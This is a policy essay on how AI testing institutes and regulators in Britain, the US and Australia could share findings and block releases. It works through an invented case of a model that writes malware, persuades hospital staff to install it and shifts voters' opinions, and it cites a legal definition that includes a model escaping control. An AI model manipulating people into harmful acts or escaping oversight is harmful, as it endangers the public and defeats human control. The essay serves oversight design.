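Ring-fencing a unit protects it from the rest of its agency but not from the government. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was entitled to its own funding from the Federal Reserve, but in 2025 President Trump put his budget director, Russell Vought, in charge of it. Its new managers tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 staff before a judge blocked them.

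News of the persuasive hacking model would spread fastest in this kind of agency. The head of testing could tell the head of content on the day of the result, and the chief executive could ask for a joint test of whether the model can talk hospital staff into installing malware it has written. Paying for that test could be awkward, because each head might reasonably think it was the other's job, and the chief executive couldn't take the money from either of them. If an agency with £100 million reserved £55 million for content and £40 million for testing, it would have £5 million left for shared problems. However it divided its budget, the agency would also need a legal power to delay the release.

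### Two agencies with a duty to share information

Britain's competition, data protection and communications regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020 to coordinate their overlapping work, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The forum is voluntary and has no powers of its own. Its members agree a yearly plan, do joint research and try to give companies consistent advice. In 2024 they began a pilot service that gave firms a single answer to questions that concerned several regulators. The AI Security Institute isn't a member because it isn't a regulator.

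A forum like this suits planned work, but a member who unexpectedly learns something alarming has no duty to tell the others, and the law may forbid it. Under the Communications Act 2003, Ofcom generally can't disclose information about a particular business that it obtained using its powers unless the business agrees or a listed exception applies.

Parliament would therefore have to specify which findings the two agencies must share, how soon, and how much dangerous detail the sender should leave out. It should also require the recipient to reply, because otherwise an official could file a warning and forget it.

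Suppose the institute had 72 hours to tell Ofcom about any result relevant to online harm. The testers would know that malware matters to the cyber agency, but they might not realise that a 12-point shift in opinion matters to Ofcom, because they had measured only lawful conversation. If they did report it, Ofcom could question the company and ask platforms to look out for fake accounts, but it couldn't forbid the model from arguing for a political party. Both agencies could miss the combined risk if each received only the results that seemed relevant to it.

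Some parliamentarians want a body whose job is to look for such gaps. Lord Chris Holmes has proposed a statutory AI Authority that would coordinate the existing regulators and monitor systemic risks. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) similarly finds that many regulators deal with some of the harm from AI and nobody coordinates them, but it calls for a new regulator and a dedicated AI Bill. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wants "a single AI regulator" to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

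Sobel's regulator would take Britain much closer to a merger. The committee focused on discrimination, privacy and the right to redress, so a regulator that followed its priorities would start with lawyers and equality specialists. Unless it hired its own malware testers, it would have to rely on the institute's, and Parliament would still have to write the rules for sharing.

### Reports to an emergency office and a banking regulator

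California and New York instead require companies rather than testers to report, and the office that receives the reports has no role in regulating speech.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Office that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
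| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's emergency office normally deals with fires and earthquakes, and New York's financial regulator supervises banks and insurers. Neither has a record on speech for critics to attack. California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out speech, including persuasion. It requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, the same threshold OpenAI uses for its legal duties. The harm must come from a weapon of mass destruction, a model that commits a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

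A 2022 California law had already required large social media companies to tell the state's attorney general how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court found that those requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The state dropped them in a settlement the next year. Legislators who want a reporting law to survive in an American court therefore have good reason not to require companies to report their opinions.

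Under the California law, the emergency office would learn about the hacking model slowly. A worrying test result isn't an incident, so the 15-day reporting deadline wouldn't apply. Large developers must send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. So the office might first read about the malware on launch day, and it has no power to delay a launch. If the model only writes malware for a human attacker to use, the result might not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The company would have no duty to report the persuasion result.

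The separation from speech regulation is also incomplete, because California's attorney general can both sue a developer over a missing report and enforce social media laws.

Congress may override both state laws. A draft federal bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would suspend state AI laws for three years and write the federal testing centre into law, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed the draft. The centre would develop voluntary guidance, so companies could lose a duty to report to the states and have only voluntary cooperation with the federal government in its place.

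### One laboratory for several regulators

A testing body can also work like a public laboratory. Regulators send it questions, it returns measurements, and the regulators decide what to do. Britain did something similar in 2026. Westminster Brief reported that after the AI Security Institute's early tests of Mythos and Fable, the government worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on how to protect themselves.

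Australia divides online safety regulation and AI model testing between two bodies that answer to different ministers. The eSafety Commissioner, established in 2015, can order the removal of abusive material and seek heavy fines. Since December 2024 it has also enforced standards that require many generative AI services to limit child abuse and pro-terrorist material. In November 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute in the industry department, with about A$30 million in funding, to begin work in early 2026. The government asked the institute to test models and advise ministers and regulators on gaps in the law, but not to regulate anyone itself.

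A laboratory can serve several regulators well and still find a problem that none of them is responsible for. If the hacking model arrived in Australia, the institute could pass the malware result within a day to the country's signals intelligence agency, which handles cyber defence, but it would have no obvious place to send the persuasion result. The eSafety Commissioner deals with abuse and illegal material rather than politics. The communications regulator oversees only a voluntary industry code on misinformation, because the government withdrew a bill in November 2024 that would have given it stronger powers.

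A laboratory with several clients also needs a rule about whose tests go first. Ofcom collects fees from the industries it regulates, while the AI Security Institute depends on the funding ministers choose to give it. If regulators could buy tests, the one with the most fee income might gradually turn the laboratory into one that mainly tests for content problems, without anyone having decided to merge the two jobs. A government could prevent this by funding tests for catastrophic risks from a core grant and letting regulators pay only for additional staff.

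Private firms could do some of the testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute help set requirements for firms that do testing in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify those that meet them. They accept that this would go beyond the institute's current remit and need a political decision. Using these firms would relieve the institute's engineers of routine work, but a certified private firm would have even less authority than the institute to demand an unreleased model.

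### Giving the testers a basis in law

The American centre and the British institute still depend on ministers' support and companies' goodwill, and legislators in both countries are trying to change parts of this.

Obernolte and four colleagues, including the Democrat Valerie Foushee, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would make the centre permanent and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress gave it in 2026. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

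The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, thought the right figure might be higher still (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). But Congress authorises spending and provides the money in separate steps, so even $100 million in the bill would not guarantee the funding.

The bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) also describes a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and become a separate agency of the Commerce Department, and whether it needs more authority. A separate agency would have a clearer budget, but a hostile president could also target it more easily.

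On the same day, the committee approved a separate bill for NIST to support research on how to tell where digital content came from. Because the subjects are in different bills, a dispute over political deepfakes need not delay the testing centre. Obernolte's larger draft with Trahan risks such a delay because it ties the centre to the override of state laws, which many people oppose for reasons unrelated to testing. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

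The House bill would change little at first for the hacking model. The centre would have more staff to test the malware, but it could do so only if the company volunteered the model. The centre would then have to persuade someone else to act.

British MPs have proposed going further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the UK's rules for frontier AI, including no statutory access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt a release. The committee praises the AI Security Institute but notes that it "is not a regulator". It argues that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

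The committee thinks researchers should inform decisions about acceptable risk, but the government should make those decisions and answer to Parliament for them. The committee lists access to models and the power to stop a release as separate gaps, so Parliament could assign them to different bodies. The institute could gain a right to demand access to a model, while a regulator or minister decided whether to block its release. This would keep most of what Araujo and colleagues valued in a body without coercive powers.

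The committee also wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and a framework of digital rights with remedies for individuals. It wants these approaches to work together, and asks ministers to explain how new laws would fit with existing ones. They would have to address the boundary with Ofcom's remit, because a duty to prevent harm could easily extend to what a chatbot writes.

With these powers, the institute could demand the hacking model well before its release date, and three weeks might be enough to test the malware and order a delay. The response to the persuasion result would depend on how Parliament filled another gap in the committee's list, the lack of an agreed definition of which harms and risks are acceptable. If Parliament defined harm as deaths and damage, the law would not cover the 12-point shift. If it included damage to democracy, a minister might have to decide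 whether to hold back a persuasive model eight weeks before an election in which he was a candidate.

The government hasn't committed to a bill. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee in September that he was still considering the full range of interventions. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that he was reluctant to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because he thought copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier model in Britain. A lawyer told Breese that this was an overstatement, since copyright owners usually have to sue.

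By the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham sounded more worried. He told a committee of MPs that developers should report incidents quickly and that independent experts should check how they manage risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, includes a transcript. Burnham presented these as principles for talks during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He didn't say which institution would receive the reports or employ the experts. If he wants Ofcom to be told about the same incidents, the rules will have to require it.

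### A standards body that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed another arrangement in July 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an organisation funded by the industry, staffed by technical experts and overseen by the US government. It would review frontier models before release. According to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026), it could also slow the industry if the risks became serious enough.

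The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit body that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and it can fine, suspend or expel them. It has this power because federal law requires nearly every broker who deals with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

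AI companies already have a weaker body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. The Forum can't stop a release, and a company that dislikes its advice can leave. To give Hassabis's body FINRA's authority, Congress would have to make membership a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States. Even then, an American body could do little about an open-weight model that a Chinese company puts online.

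A body funded by the industry could pay engineers close to what the laboratories pay, and a new president couldn't close it by cutting a budget. But companies that fund their own overseer may expect some leniency from it, and each would worry about showing an unreleased model to a body that its competitors help to run. Companies that agreed to slow down together might also need protection from competition law.

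FINRA's history shows the risk of gaps between oversight bodies. Its examiners regularly visited the brokerage firm of Bernard Madoff, whose fraud cost investors billions of dollars before it collapsed in 2008. But Madoff ran the fraud through his investment advisory business, over which FINRA had no authority. The SEC had that authority and received several detailed complaints, but it missed the fraud too.

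Hassabis's body would see the hacking model before the public did and could probably hold it back within the three weeks. He justifies the proposal with cyber, biological and nuclear dangers, so the review might not cover the persuasion result, even though Google tracks manipulation in its own framework. If it did, Republicans who object to government pressure on speech would notice that a federal agency was supervising the people who measured persuasion. Leaving persuasion out would make the body easier to create, but less likely to check whether the model could gain access to a hospital by persuading people.

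### Handing over a finding

The hospital question has a fairly simple solution in air traffic control, where a controller remains responsible for an aircraft until the next controller accepts it. A law could apply the same rule to test results, so that the body that first found the malware stayed responsible for the combined risk until another body accepted it in writing. This would work between two agencies or between two parts of the same agency, and it would produce a record of who had refused responsibility.

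The 12-point shift is harder to address because none of these designs gives anyone clear power over lawful persuasion, and democracies have good reasons to be wary of creating that power. Publishing the measurement requires much less authority than blocking the model. In the invented case, the tester could release the figure eight weeks before the vote, without the prompts that produced it. Parties and election officials would have time to prepare, and journalists could ask the company whether it planned to let campaigns use the model. The tester would need a legal duty to publish such results before an election, because a government ahead in the polls might prefer to wait.
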